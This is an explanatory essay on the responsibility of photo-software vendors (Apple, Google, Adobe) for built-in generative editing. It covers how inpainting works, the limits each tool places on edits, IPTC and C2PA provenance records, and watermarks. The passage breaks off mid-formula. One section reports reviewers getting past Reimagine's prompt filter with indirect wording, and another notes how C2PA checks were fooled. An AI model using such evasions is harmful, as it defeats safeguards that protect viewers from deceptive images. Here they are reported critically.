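# The responsibility of creative software vendors for built-in generative editing

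## What generative editing is and who answers for it

Generative editing means changing part of an existing picture with pixels that a generative model generates. A generative model is a program that has learned from a very large collection of pictures how to produce new ones. Many people first used such models in standalone generators, which are services mainly for making pictures with AI. Since 2023, software companies have also built them into programs that people already use for other work, such as Photoshop or the photo app on a phone. A generative editor built into such a program is an embedded tool, and the company that offers it to users is its vendor, whether or not that company made the model.

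The vendor decides what the tool can do and what the saved file will disclose. It doesn't take the photograph or ask for the change, and it usually doesn't know where the finished picture will go. How much responsibility this gives the vendor depends partly on what the tool does to the photograph and partly on who else was involved in the edit.

A user has a phone photo of a city street, with a bystander walking through one side of the frame and a building in the background. Before sharing the photo, the user wants to (a) remove the bystander, (b) widen the frame to show more of the street, and (c) add smoke to the building.

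### How a model changes a photograph

A retoucher working by hand would clone out the bystander by copying clean pavement and wall from elsewhere in the picture, painting the copy over the figure, and softening the edges until the join no longer shows. Early software automated much the same idea. According to *Self-Prompting Diffusion Transformer for Open-Vocabulary Scene Text Editing via In-Context Learning* (2026), it spread existing patches into the gap, while most recent programs use diffusion models, which build a picture out of random noise.

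The task is called inpainting, which *OutDreamer* (2025) defines as filling missing or hidden regions with plausible, natural content. The content can only be plausible because the camera never recorded the wall behind the bystander, so neither a retoucher nor a model can recover it. Cloning copies something the camera recorded elsewhere, whereas a model generates new content that fits.

To train a diffusion model, engineers blend clean pictures with noise in varying proportions and teach the model to find the way back. Many current editors use a variant called flow matching, for which the arithmetic is short. Write x for the clean picture, ε for pure noise and t for a number between 0 and 1. The blend is

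z = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

and the model learns to predict v = ε − x, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. To generate, the software starts from pure noise (t = 1) and moves in small steps against the predicted direction until t reaches 0. At any point z − t·v gives a one-step guess at the finished picture, an estimate that *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026) builds into its own editing method. The typed request goes in as a further input and steers each prediction. Usually all of this happens on a compressed version of the picture, a small grid of numbers that another network turns back into pixels at the end.

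For inpainting, the software also needs a mask, a map of which pixels may change. The user can brush over the bystander, or the program can work out the outline itself. Engineers can keep changes inside the mask in two ways. They can leave the model as it is and, at every step, overwrite everything outside the mask with the original picture, blended with the right amount of noise, so that the generated part has to fit its real surroundings. Or they can train the model further, with the mask and the picture with a hole in it as extra inputs. Seams between old and new pixels were long a known weakness of both inpainting and frame extension, and *Towards Seamless Borders* (2025) is one attempt to remove them. Because the noise is random, a second run gives a different result, so several tools offer a choice.

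Outpainting extends a photograph beyond its original frame. The model has real pixels on only one side of the masked area, so it is much less constrained than when it fills an area inside the photograph. It can continue the pavement and the row of shops, but an added shop would match the real street only by chance.

Some models can edit a picture from a typed instruction without a mask. Engineers train them on triples: a picture, an instruction, and the edited picture. Such triples are scarce, and the makers of one early model, InstructPix2Pix, generated theirs with a language model and a diffusion model, according to *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026). FLUX.1 Kontext, a well-known recent model from Black Forest Labs, takes the whole photograph plus a sentence such as "add smoke to the building" and generates a complete new picture. *Boosting Monocular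 Metric Depth Estimation via Bokeh Rendering* (2025) classes this as conditional generation rather than masked inpainting. In *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), the developers report that a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels takes three to five seconds to generate and that there is little visual drift over several rounds of edits.

When a model redraws a whole picture, even the face of a passer-by whom the user never meant to change is the model's work, however close it comes to the original. With a mask, the software can guarantee that the rest of the picture stays the same. Photoshop now offers both kinds of edit. Its masked instruction tool leaves everything outside the mask untouched, while its Prompt to Edit command transforms the entire image with no selection (Subramaniam, 2026, *New Photoshop innovations bring you more choice and control*). A single command can also cover both kinds without making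 the difference obvious. When Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, first let users choose between models for its Generative Fill command, the photography magazine Capture advised them to select only the part they wanted to change if they used Adobe's own Firefly model, and the entire image if they used a Google or Black Forest Labs model (*Photoshop adds Nano Banana and Kontext Pro to Generative Fill*).

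### From a Photoshop beta to every new iPhone

Adobe released a generative editing tool before Google, although Google previewed its own first. On 10 May 2023, *Magic Editor in Google Photos* (Ben-Yair, 2023) previewed an editor that could move a boy to the centre of his birthday picture and generate the missing parts of the bench and balloons. People were already editing 1.7 billion photos a month in Google Photos, mostly with much simpler tools. Thirteen days later, Adobe added Generative Fill to the test version of Photoshop. Users could type a request to add, remove or replace content or to extend the edges of an image, though Adobe (2023) barred commercial use and anyone under 18 at that stage. Google released Magic Editor to the public on 12 October 2023 with its Pixel 8 phones. *4 new Google Photos features on Pixel 8 and Pixel 8 Pro* (Berrada, 2023) describes how users could tap an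 object, drag it elsewhere, pinch to resize it, or replace a grey sky with a sunset.

The audience then widened. From 15 May 2024, Google stopped requiring a subscription for many of its AI editing tools. Berrada (2024) had announced the change in April in *AI editing tools are coming to all Google Photos users*. That August, Magic Editor on the Pixel 9 gained Reimagine, and Google (2024) invited users to change the grass, sky, trees or furniture by describing what they wanted in a text box. Reimagine mattered because it let phone owners add new things to a photograph by asking for them.

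Apple's Clean Up tool came later, on 28 October 2024 with iOS 18.1, and could only remove things. Apple (2024) presented it as a way to get rid of distractions "while staying true to the moment", and promised a separate app, Image Playground, for "playful images".

In 2025 Google gave eligible Android users in the US an editor that takes spoken requests, such as "make it better", so they no longer had to type (Google, 2025). In the same week Adobe opened Generative Fill to models from Google and Black Forest Labs (*Photoshop Beta expands Generative Fill*, 2025).

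iOS 27, which Apple released on 14 September 2026, brought the iPhone much closer to its rivals, a change of position for a company that had promised only tidying. An Extend tool widens the frame. Spatial Reframing lets the user drag a photo to shift the camera's apparent position, and the model draws whatever the new angle would reveal. Apple (2026) also rebuilt Image Playground to produce photorealistic pictures; the old version made "weird, cartoonish ones", in the words of Engadget's *iOS 27 gets new AI photo editing tools* (2026). Clean Up now handles larger objects too, according to the release notes in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*.

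When Generative Fill was first released, users had to select an area and type a request. Within two and a half years, they could edit a photo by saying three words to Google Photos. Photoshop is also moving toward less work for the user. In November 2026, Adobe (2026) previewed connections that will let AI agents from other companies work directly in a user's Photoshop files.

### Who controls what

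A model maker, a vendor, a user and usually a platform stand between the street photograph and the person who sees it. Each controls something the others do not.

| Party | Example | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Black Forest Labs | Training data; what the model draws well or refuses to draw; in some cases a watermark in the output |
| Vendor | Adobe, for Photoshop | Which models and edits the tool offers; what the saved file records; the terms of use; the user's account |
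| User | The person with the street photograph | The picture, the request, which result to keep, where to post it and with what caption |
| Platform | A social network or search engine | Whether the file's record survives the upload; whether people see a label; what stays online |
| Viewer | Anyone who sees the picture | Whether to check it, believe it or pass it on |

The same company often appears in several rows. Google makes image models, builds them into Google Photos and runs a search engine where strangers may find the results. Apple built its newest models in collaboration with Google, so it is a vendor and also partly a model maker.

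Adobe is the most complicated case because it makes Firefly and also offers other companies' models inside its own programs. Its help page on these partner models, updated on 10 November 2026, lists models from Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs for various Photoshop commands. Few people adjusting a photograph with Generative Restyle, a tool that turns typed edits into sliders, would guess that the page lists it with Veo 3.1 Fast, a Google video model.

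The page gives two answers about who is responsible for the choice of model. Users are "responsible for determining whether a partner model is appropriate" for their project and must accept a pop-up notice before using one. For its business customers, though, Adobe counts partner models as part of its own products, not as third-party providers. Both can hold as contract terms, but the business version fits the facts better because Adobe decides which models to offer and admits only those whose developers or hosts agree by contract not to train on customers' content. Adobe names demand, feasibility and quality as its criteria for adding a model. It does not list safety, although it does not present the list as complete.

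A vendor that uses another company's model also gives up some control. When Google decided to retire its Gemini 2.5 image model from October 2026, Adobe had to schedule the model's removal from its apps. If outside agents start operating Photoshop, another company's software will control the application in the user's place.

Vendors have very little say over what happens to a file once it is shared. In *How Adobe designed its Firefly generative AI model with transparency and disclosure*, a case study it wrote for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Adobe acknowledges that a social media platform might strip out the information Adobe attached to a file. A platform can also choose to use that information. Richardson (2024), in *How we’re increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA*, set out plans for Google's image search to show whether someone had made or edited a picture with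 AI tools, provided the file still carried the record. Viewers depend on all of these decisions but can influence almost none of them.

Some software runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Such software may have no vendor in the usual sense. In that case, the user takes on most of the responsibilities in the vendor's row of the table.

### What a vendor can do

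A vendor can influence in three ways how people use its editing tool. It can limit the edits by blocking some requests or leaving out some commands. It can mark the results so that others can later tell they were edited. And it can forbid misuse in its terms and act against people who break them.

Adobe used all three from early on. When it launched Generative Fill, it blocked certain copyrighted, violent and sexual keywords in prompts and relied on its terms of use for the rest, according to Verdict's *Adobe launches generative AI text to photo tool in Photoshop* (2023). Files from its Firefly service carried a provenance record, which is attached information about how someone made or changed the file. The terms forbade users to remove that record, and Adobe reserved the right to act against the accounts of people who spread deceptive content that could cause real harm.

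Each of the three means has a different weakness. Limits on edits block honest users as well as dishonest ones, and a user who is refused can switch to another program. A ban works only if the vendor learns of the misuse, which is hard once the picture has left its software. Marking interferes least with what people want to do, which may be why vendors talk about it most, but it helps only if the record survives and viewers look for it. Marking relies on a few techniques, which vendors often combine.

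Metadata is information stored in an image file alongside the picture, such as when the photo was taken, the camera model or the program that last saved it. It is separate from the pixels, so anyone can delete or rewrite it without changing how the picture looks.

A digital signature is a code that the holder of a secret key computes from some data, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The check fails if the data changes afterwards. A valid signature therefore shows which key signed the data and that the data has not changed since, but not that the data was true.

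An invisible watermark is a pattern hidden in the pixels that a matching detector can find. It stays in the picture even when the metadata is gone, but it can hold only a little information, and people without access to the detector cannot read it.

Adobe argues in its case study that signed metadata and watermarks complement each other, since a malicious user can strip the metadata however good the signature is. Adobe's signed records, known publicly as Content Credentials, follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Apple's announcement of the iOS 27 photo tools mentions only a watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID.

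## Deciding which edits the tool will make

A photo app can make only the edits its vendor has built in. If an app has no command for adding smoke to a building, nobody will use it to add smoke, whatever the terms of use allow, and the vendor will have no such misuse to detect afterwards. The vendor therefore decides the range of edits first, before it knows who will use the tool or why.

Vendors differ widely in which edits they allow. An app might only remove things or might add whatever the user describes, and it might limit the model to the background or let it change a face. A button such as Clean Up does one job, but a text box accepts any request, so the vendor has to separate acceptable requests from unacceptable ones, usually with an automatic filter. Repetition also matters, because a user who can rerun the tool on its own output can turn a small permitted change into a large one.

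### Apple's removal-only tool

Shortly before Apple's Clean Up came out in October 2024, Craig Federighi, the company's head of software, explained the tool's limits to Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal. TechRadar's *Accuracy over fantasy* reported the interview. Stern used Clean Up to remove a water bottle from the edge of a picture, and Federighi said that Apple staff had argued at length even about that. Many customers wanted to remove details that "don't fundamentally change the meaning of what happened", so Apple took what he called a "small step". He was concerned because people rely on photographs as "indicative of reality".

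Apple applied the same reasoning to Image Playground. Federighi said its model could produce photorealistic pictures, but Apple limited it to other styles so that nobody would mistake a generated picture of Stern in a fuzzy hat for a photograph. Samsung took a very different view at the time, claiming that "There is no such thing as a real picture," as quoted by TechRadar.

Federighi's test was about meaning, which an editing program can't measure, though it can detect the size of the selected area, whether the area contains a face, and whether the user wants to remove or add something. Apple could build a rule of "remove but don't add," but that rule only roughly matches Federighi's test.

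Poor results also limited what users could do with the first version of Clean Up. It ran entirely on the phone, and Allison Johnson, who reviews phones for The Verge, found that it left odd marks and was usually more trouble than it was worth. According to MacRumors' *What's New in the iOS 27 Photos App*, it worked best on small items with simple surroundings. So although no rule stopped users from removing a crowd, they could hardly do it convincingly. The iOS 27 version is still a removal tool, but it can use larger models on Apple's servers. PetaPixel's *Apple’s Photos App is Getting Three New AI-Powered Editing Tools* (2026) describes Apple taking several people out of a scene at the June 2026 launch event without making the background look fake.

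### The limits in iOS 27

Jon McCormack, who runs Apple's camera and photos software, said in an interview that June that Extend enlarges the frame by up to 25 per cent and works only once on a photo. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains the goal of iOS 27’s new AI features in Photos*, he said Apple wanted to help people "refine" a memory, by which he meant giving a tightly framed subject some space or straightening a horizon without cutting off the edges. Apple tested various amounts and settled on 25 per cent. The one-time limit stops people from extending a photo repeatedly.

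*Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, based on another interview with McCormack, describes two more limits, both on editing people. Clean Up won't remove the main subject of a photo. The Photos app won't alter the pixels of the main subject's face, and generated pixels are limited to the background.

How strict the 25 per cent limit is depends on what Apple measures. 9to5Mac describes it as 25 per cent on each side. A photo extended that far on all four sides has 2.25 times its original area, so about 56 per cent of the resulting picture is generated. The generated share is 36 per cent if the limit applies to total width and height, and 20 per cent if it applies to area. Johnson, who tried the June test version, found that Extend added only "a little bit of padding", which suggests one of the smaller figures.

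The released software partly matches these descriptions. The general editing page of Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 lists Clean Up, Extend and Reframe as the Apple Intelligence tools in Photos and gives no instructions for typed edits. MacRumors' *First Look at AI Camera and Photos Features in iOS 27 Revealed* (2026) cites a report by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that Apple was testing typed or spoken editing in Photos for jobs such as cropping and colour, but that the feature might miss the first release.

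Sources conflict on how far Extend can expand a photo. Engadget's *How to use the AI Clean Up tool in iOS 27* tells readers to pinch to zoom out "as much as you want", which contradicts McCormack. Engadget's wording may just be loose, since McCormack was explaining a deliberate rule and gave the number. Extend certainly has limits. *How to Extend a Photo on Your iPhone with iOS 27* (Hays, 2026) reports that an August test version rejected some photos altogether, with the notice "None of the edges can be extended."

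The promise about faces is harder to reconcile with Spatial Reframing, which changes the angle of a photo after it is taken. Apple says the feature generates new content only where the perspective has shifted, but in a close-up the perspective of the face shifts too. In *Apple’s new AI photo editing tools mostly work, for better and worse*, Johnson reframed selfies and found that the model had to fill in facial detail, which left some faces skewed. Engadget suggests Reframe for a photo in which the user wasn't looking at the camera. TechRadar's *Congratulations, Apple Intelligence can now effectively generate fake images* describes a demonstration in which Apple's staff shifted the subject, a seated woman, slightly within the frame. So the rule about faces may hold for Clean Up and Extend, but it doesn't describe Reframe well.

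Reframe can also add people. Johnson used it on a photo from an Apple event in which one of the executives on stage was mostly hidden, and the model generated a stranger sitting next to Federighi. This happened even though Apple limits how far the user can move the viewpoint, to roughly the distance an arm could have moved when taking the photo, by Johnson's estimate. Engadget's guide also warns that the tool sometimes produces objects or people who weren't there.

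McCormack talks about refining a memory "that you recorded", but the tools don't require the user to have taken the picture. They work on old photos and on pictures from other companies' cameras, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Bring AI Reframing and Editing Tools to Photos App* (2026).

### The other app on the same phone

Apple's limits apply to the Photos app, but the rebuilt Image Playground on the same phones has far fewer. A user can start from a real photograph, type a description of a change or circle an area to alter, and get a photorealistic result. MacRumors gives the example of adding a realistic hat to a photo of a friend, which creates almost exactly the confusion Federighi said in 2024 that Apple wanted to avoid.

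In its launch demonstration, Apple asked Image Playground to edit a photograph of a real woman so that she was holding a chocolate cake. *Apple is embracing the fantasy of AI photo editing* (Weatherbed, 2026) points out that the tool also replaced the background and her outfit, which nobody had requested. Weatherbed infers that Apple changed its mind because it now trusts the SynthID watermark to show people which pictures are AI-made. The inference is reasonable, since Apple announced photorealism and the watermark together.

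Amateur Photographer's *In my opinion Apple is about to take a very dangerous step* argues that Image Playground undercuts Apple's claim to be more careful than its competitors. The criticism is fair. Keeping Image Playground separate from Photos has some value, because someone straightening a horizon in Photos won't add a hat by accident. But it does little for people who later see an edited picture, which looks like a photograph whichever app was used. Image Playground also has daily usage limits, but these control Apple's server costs, and subscribers to extra iCloud storage get higher limits.

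### Google's move from refusing faces to editing them

Google began with limits much like Apple's current ones. Soon after the Pixel 8 went on sale in 2023, Android Authority's *Google Photos' Magic Editor will refuse to make these edits* published error messages from the app's code. Magic Editor refused to edit faces, parts of bodies, ID cards or receipts. It also refused to erase or move large selections, or to move an object so far that the model would have to generate too much. When Android Authority tried an older version of the app, it blocked edits to faces and ID cards but allowed them on an invoice. Droid Life's *Here’s What Magic Editor Won’t Do* contrasted these limits with Photoshop, where a user could keep expanding an image without end.

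Reimagine, the text box that Google added to Magic Editor in 2024, kept the restriction on people, so users could select only the non-human parts of a scene. Johnson and colleagues at The Verge spent a week testing what it would add to their own photos. Johnson reported in *Google's AI 'Reimagine' tool helped us add wrecks, disasters, and corpses* that they produced car wrecks, smoking bombs in public places, drug paraphernalia, and sheets that seemed to cover bloody corpses. The lighting, shadows and perspective usually matched the original photo.

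Some of these took careful wording because the filter caught obvious requests, so the testers described what a covered body would look like. Any text box has this weakness, because a filter that looks for forbidden words can't anticipate every harmless-sounding description of a forbidden thing. Users can also make a misleading picture without using any forbidden words. A wrecked car is an ordinary thing to want in a film poster, and whether it deceives anyone depends on the caption.

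Google replied that it designs its tools "to respect the intent of user prompts" and that they may therefore produce offensive content when a user asks for it. It added that it has policies and guardrails and would keep improving them. A critic quoted in The Media Leader objected that Google had put the feature straight into a new line of phones without first testing it on a small group. This is a good objection, since a handful of reviewers found the problems within a week.

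There is little evidence about what Google changed afterwards. The clearest case involves Pixel Studio, a separate image generator on the Pixel 9. Reporters at Digital Trends had used it to draw cartoon characters taking cocaine, and after they spoke to Google it no longer would, according to MacRumors' *Google's Pixel AI Image Creation and Editing Tools Are Kind of Terrifying* (2024). For Reimagine, the main account is an undated and unsigned article, *7 wild photos the Pixel 9's Reimagine feature can generate*. Its writer thought Google had "mostly buttoned things up" by removing the most obvious routes to offensive pictures, but still got something like a bloody sheet with some effort, and turned a vase of flowers into a jar of teeth. Reimagine also rejected some normal requests, and the writer never managed to add a werewolf. If this one person's experience is typical, Google made offensive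 edits harder but still possible, and made the tool more annoying for harmless uses.

Google then allowed much more. Its conversational editor, released with the Pixel 10 in 2025, accepts several requests in one sentence and follow-up requests after each result. Google suggested changing the background or putting a party hat or sunglasses on the main subject. That November, the company added edits to faces. *6 new things you can do with AI in Google Photos* (Marzan, 2025) gives the example "Remove Riley's sunglasses, open my eyes, make Engel smile and open her eyes." The app uses other pictures of the same people in the user's library to get their faces right. Google brought these edits to India in January 2026 (Google, 2026).

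In two years, Google Photos went from showing an error message about faces to advertising a command that makes a friend smile. Adding a smile is a small change to the pixels, but it can easily change what people infer from the picture about that friend's day. The remaining limits concern the user's age and account more than the content of the edit. According to Google's help page *Edit your photos*, editing by request is available only to adults with personal accounts, which excludes school accounts.

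Apple's 2026 limits on faces, subjects and the amount of generated content look a lot like Google's in 2023. Google has since dropped its limits, and Apple may not do the same, but its Photos app now competes with Google's less restricted one.

### What Photoshop leaves to the user

Adobe's *Select an AI model for generative control* gives one set of steps for Generative Fill and Generative Expand, which widens the frame. The steps are the same whether the user has selected a cloud or a person's face. If the result isn't right, the user refines the selection or the prompt and tries again.

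This procedure has nothing like Apple's one-time rule, although repetition costs money. A fill with Adobe's Firefly model uses one of the credits that come with a subscription. In Photoshop, a fill with Google's Gemini 3.1 uses 10 to 40 credits, depending on output size.

Adobe says it offers outside models so that users can "be free to use the model that best suits your needs". Each model maker decides what its own model will draw, so the limits on an edit partly depend on the model. A request that fails with one may succeed with another in the same menu. Administrators at Adobe's large business customers can decide which models each employee may use, so a newspaper could withhold outside models from its picture desk. But these permissions apply to models, not kinds of edit, so they wouldn't stop someone from adding smoke to a photo with an allowed model.

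Some of the difference between Adobe and Apple comes from what their programs are for. People use Photoshop to make advertisements and book covers, and a rule against adding things would make it useless for that work. Purpose explains less of the difference between Apple and Google, because Apple Photos and Google Photos do the same job for much the same people.

### The street photograph in each program

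The table shows which command each program offers for the three edits to the street photograph. A filter may still block a particular request.

| Edit | Apple Photos | Apple Image Playground | Google Photos | Adobe Photoshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the bystander | Clean Up, unless the bystander counts as the main subject | Typed request, or mark the area | Magic Eraser or typed request | Generative Fill |
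| Widen the frame | Extend, once, by up to 25 per cent; some photos rejected | Typed request; choice of picture shape | Auto frame or typed request | Generative Expand, repeatedly |
| Add smoke to the building | No command | Typed request | Reimagine or typed request | Generative Fill or Prompt to Edit |

The programs handle the bystander in nearly the same way. They differ somewhat on the frame, because Apple Photos generates a narrower strip of street than Photoshop can. Only Apple Photos does not allow the smoke, though an iPhone owner can use Image Playground for that.

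### What limits can prevent

The case for limits is that they can stop a false picture from being made, for example by not letting users add smoke to suggest a fire, whereas marking can only warn people about a picture that already exists.

The usual objection to restricting built-in editing is that users can install something else. Android Central's *The Pixel 9 isn't the only way to make unhinged AI pictures* made this point during the Reimagine controversy, when iPhone owners could already make equally convincing fakes with other software. The App Store has many such programs, and some open-source editors have no limits. The objection is correct about people who have already decided to deceive, because Apple's rules will delay them by only a few minutes.

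Most people who might post a misleading picture probably aren't very determined. Johnson complained that Reimagine let people add a realistic car crash with a line of text on an ordinary phone, when this had recently taken time, skill and expensive software. Thomson (2025), in *Tools like Apple’s photo Clean Up are yet another nail*, makes a similar point about the default photo app, which people don't have to download, pay for or learn. Limiting the default app brings back a little of that effort. How many people this deters is a guess, but it will deter fewer when the same vendor's less restricted app is already on the phone, as Image Playground is.

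A second objection is that removal alone can change what people conclude from a photo. Suppose the user posts the street photograph to show that everyone stayed indoors during a curfew. Removing the bystander makes the picture false, while a puff of smoke added as an obvious joke may mislead nobody. McCormack said of Apple's tools that "There was nothing that became fake", but that is true only if what the user removed didn't matter. Clean Up also suggests removals itself, and when Thomson tried it on a photo of a city square, it highlighted several people as possible distractions. Protecting the main subject doesn't solve this, because the person who matters most as evidence may be at the edge of the frame.

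Removal-only tools still prevent the worst cases in The Verge's test. With Clean Up, a user can remove a witness from a photo but can't add a corpse to the pavement. An addition can falsely implicate someone, which a removal rarely does. Apple's original decision to allow only removals was a sensible way to reduce harm, though it never guaranteed that a photo would stay accurate.

Limits also protect honest users. When Johnson extended a photo of a room, the model put a potted plant on a side table. When she extended a photo of a rally car, it added a second side mirror, which the real car probably had. She had asked for neither. A ban on deception can't prevent such additions, because the user isn't trying to deceive anyone, and neither can a filter on requests, because the user never requested them. Limiting the generated area does help, since a narrow strip has less room for invented objects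 or people. The argument that people can install another app doesn't apply to these users, because they don't want a fake. The 25 per cent rule makes more sense as protection for them than as a defence against fraud.

By the same reasoning, Reframe is the weakest part of Apple's design. Johnson found its results most believable when the subject was far away and the picture barely changed, and strangest in close-ups, where the tool has the most to fill in. The user can at least compare the edit with the original. After an extension, Photos shows a notice that a tap will bring up the original, and Google Photos shows it when the user holds a finger on the preview. A user who looks carefully at both versions will notice the extra plant or man and can discard the edit.

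## How an edit is recorded in the file

A stranger who sees the street photograph online has no original to compare it with, so they can learn that a model changed it only if that information travels with the picture. Vendors can put the information in IPTC metadata, a signed C2PA record or an invisible watermark.

### The IPTC field

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, maintains the metadata fields that photographers use for captions, credits and copyright. One of them, Digital Source Type, records a picture's origin. Programs fill it with a value from a fixed list defined in IPTC's *Digital Source Type*. Five of the values cover most of what could happen to the street photograph.

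| Value in the file | Public name | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| digitalCapture | Digital capture sampled from real life | A camera takes the photo |
| computationalCapture | Multi-frame computational capture sampled from real life | A phone merges several exposures into one photo |
| humanEdits | Human-edited media | A retoucher clones out the bystander by hand |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Edited using Generative AI | A model removes the bystander, widens the frame or adds smoke |
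| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Created using Generative AI | A model generates the whole street from a prompt |

IPTC created the value for generative edits in July 2023, two months after Adobe released Generative Fill. According to IPTC's *New digital source type term added to support inpainting outpainting*, its existing term for synthetic composites was not always specific enough for such edits.

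The list sorts pictures by method, not by effect. A retoucher and a model can both erase the bystander, but only the model's version gets the AI value. Removing a speck of dust with a model gets the same value as adding smoke with one. This is a limitation, but it has a practical reason, since a program can always identify which method it used.

Li reports in *Pixel 9 ‘Reimagine’ images adding AI watermark* that Google Photos labels some pictures "Edited using Generative AI" and others "Composite of captured elements". The second label covers Best Take, which combines faces from several shots of the same group. A camera recorded every part of the finished picture, though the moment it shows may never have happened.

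IPTC fields have no signature, so a user who wanted to hide the bystander's removal could delete the value or replace it with the one for a plain camera photo, and no check would fail. Google's *Learn about information stored on your photos* warns of this. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), gives the example of someone who changes the date on an old disaster photo so that it seems to show a current event. It suggests that checking tools show the public only information they can verify, which would exclude IPTC fields.

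### What a C2PA manifest contains

A C2PA manifest can hold a much fuller account of an edit, and the program that writes the manifest also signs it. *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, calls each statement in the manifest an assertion. Three kinds of assertion matter most for an edited photo.

Actions record what the program did, such as "opened", "cropped" or "edited". An action can also carry a source type, for which C2PA adopted IPTC's vocabulary. The open-source library documented in Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.79.4* accepts only an IPTC value or one of a few that C2PA has added.

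Ingredients are the earlier pictures that went into this one. If an ingredient had manifests of its own, the new file keeps them.

A content binding ties the manifest to one file with a hash, a short code that a program computes from data of any size. One common method always produces a code of 64 characters. If one pixel changes, the new code looks nothing like the old one, and nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same code. The program computes the hash from the file's bytes, so re-saving the photo with stronger compression breaks the match even if no viewer could see a difference.

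The program then gathers the assertions into what C2PA calls a claim, signs the claim with a secret key, and embeds everything in the image file.

A manifest may hold less in practice than the standard allows. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* lists what its records may include: the name and version of the AI system, the model, whether the user generated or edited the content, the time, and a unique identifier. The list does not include the user's request or the part of the picture that changed.

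### The street photograph after two edits

Suppose a phone signs the street photograph when the user takes it, which only some phones do. The user crops it in one program and exports it, then opens the result in a second program and has a model remove the bystander. Both programs support C2PA. In simplified form, the final file holds this chain:

| | Manifest 1 | Manifest 2 | Manifest 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
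| Program | Phone camera | First editor | Second editor |
| Ingredient | None | The original photo, with manifest 1 | The cropped photo, with manifests 1 and 2 |
| Actions | Created (source type: digital capture) | Opened; cropped | Opened; edited (source type: edited using generative AI) |
| Hash covers | The original file | The cropped file | The file without the bystander |
| Signing key belongs to | Phone maker | Vendor of the first editor | Vendor of the second editor |

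C2PA calls the last manifest in the file the active one. A viewer can compare only its hash with the picture, because the file no longer contains the original or the cropped version. The viewer can confirm that the phone maker signed manifest 1, but has to trust the two editors that this picture was made from that photo and that the first edit was only a crop.

Manifests can also hold thumbnails, which are small copies of a picture. If manifest 1 has one, a viewer may be able to see the bystander whom the user removed. That helps a fact-checker but may embarrass a user who removed the bystander to protect that person's privacy. C2PA allows a program to delete an assertion from an earlier manifest, but the new manifest must record the deletion.

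C2PA advises programs to write manifests as rarely as possible, for example once on export, because signing takes effort and a long chain is slower to check. If the user had cropped the photo and removed the bystander in one session, a single manifest would list both actions. When a user of Adobe's software combines several pictures, the chain branches, and the new manifest keeps each picture's history, including any from another company's tools.

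If the second editor did not support C2PA, it would either drop the manifests or leave them in place with a hash that no longer matched the file. A checker would report the mismatch but could not determine whether someone had been removed from the image or the file had only been made slightly smaller.

### How a checker reads the record

A checker, which C2PA calls a validator, is a program or website that takes the file and works through the record:

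1. It finds the active manifest.
2. It tests the signature with the public key in the signer's certificate. A certificate is a document in which a certification authority confirms who holds a key.
3. It traces the certificate back to an authority on C2PA's trust list.
4. It recomputes the hash of each assertion and of the file, and compares them with the signed values.
5. It checks the manifests of the ingredients.

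Version 2.1 of the standard, from September 2024, made the last step compulsory. Richardson described this version as more secure against tampering because it has stricter rules for checking a file's history.

Anyone can create a key and sign a manifest with it, but a certificate is trusted only if it comes from an authority on the trust list. C2PA requires a product to pass a conformance and security evaluation before it can get such a certificate.

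Certificates expire, so the checker also needs to know when the program signed the manifest. A separate company, called a time-stamping authority, can supply a signed date. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, a checker can then accept a signature made while the certificate was valid, even if the certificate has since expired or its issuer has revoked it. The Initiative, a group that Adobe founded to promote the standard, also reports that C2PA froze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026, but that the Initiative's Verify website still relied on that older list.

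### Where the checks have failed

Researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with colleagues from a forensics firm and the US National Security Agency, analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard and tested several widely used checkers on altered files (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*).

One problem is that the standard lets a program exclude parts of the file from the hash, such as the location, so that a user can later remove them for privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the location. When the researchers changed it, a checker displayed the false location without any warning. They also replaced time-stamps without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp.

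Stolen or misused keys are a second problem. Adam Horshack had shown that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI picture, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When the researchers checked such a file months later, Adobe's checker reported the signature as valid and another, Verifieddit, as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, which the standard does not require them to look up. The time-stamp rule makes this worse, because a fake dated before the revocation would be treated as leniently as a genuine photo.

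Records can also stop working with age. Under the specification, a manifest from a camera is supposed to remain valid indefinitely, but an image from an Arizona government trial passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

Golaszewski and colleagues blame part of this on certification, which they found relies largely on vendors' own reports and doesn't examine source code. C2PA calls its certification programme stringent, but its critics have the better evidence, since certified checkers gave opposite results for the same file. The researchers conclude that journalists and courts should not yet rely on the system. They add that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 include some of the changes they suggested, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

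Most of these faults do more harm to someone trying to prove that a photo is genuine than to a vendor disclosing an edit. If the second editor accurately records that a model changed the street photograph, that statement is still true even if the recorded location is false. But disagreement between checkers and early expiry weaken disclosure, because a viewer whose checker rejects the signature has little reason to believe the rest of the record.

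### How a watermark is detected

A watermark detector estimates the probability that the pixels contain the hidden pattern. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built its watermarking system, which had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

SynthID consists of two neural networks that the engineers train together. The encoder, f, takes a finished picture x and returns a copy, f(x), with tiny changes. The decoder, g, takes any picture and estimates whether the changes are there. In simplified form, training looks for the pair that makes this as small as possible:

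average of [ error(g(f(x)), "marked") + error(g(x), "not marked") ], provided that d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

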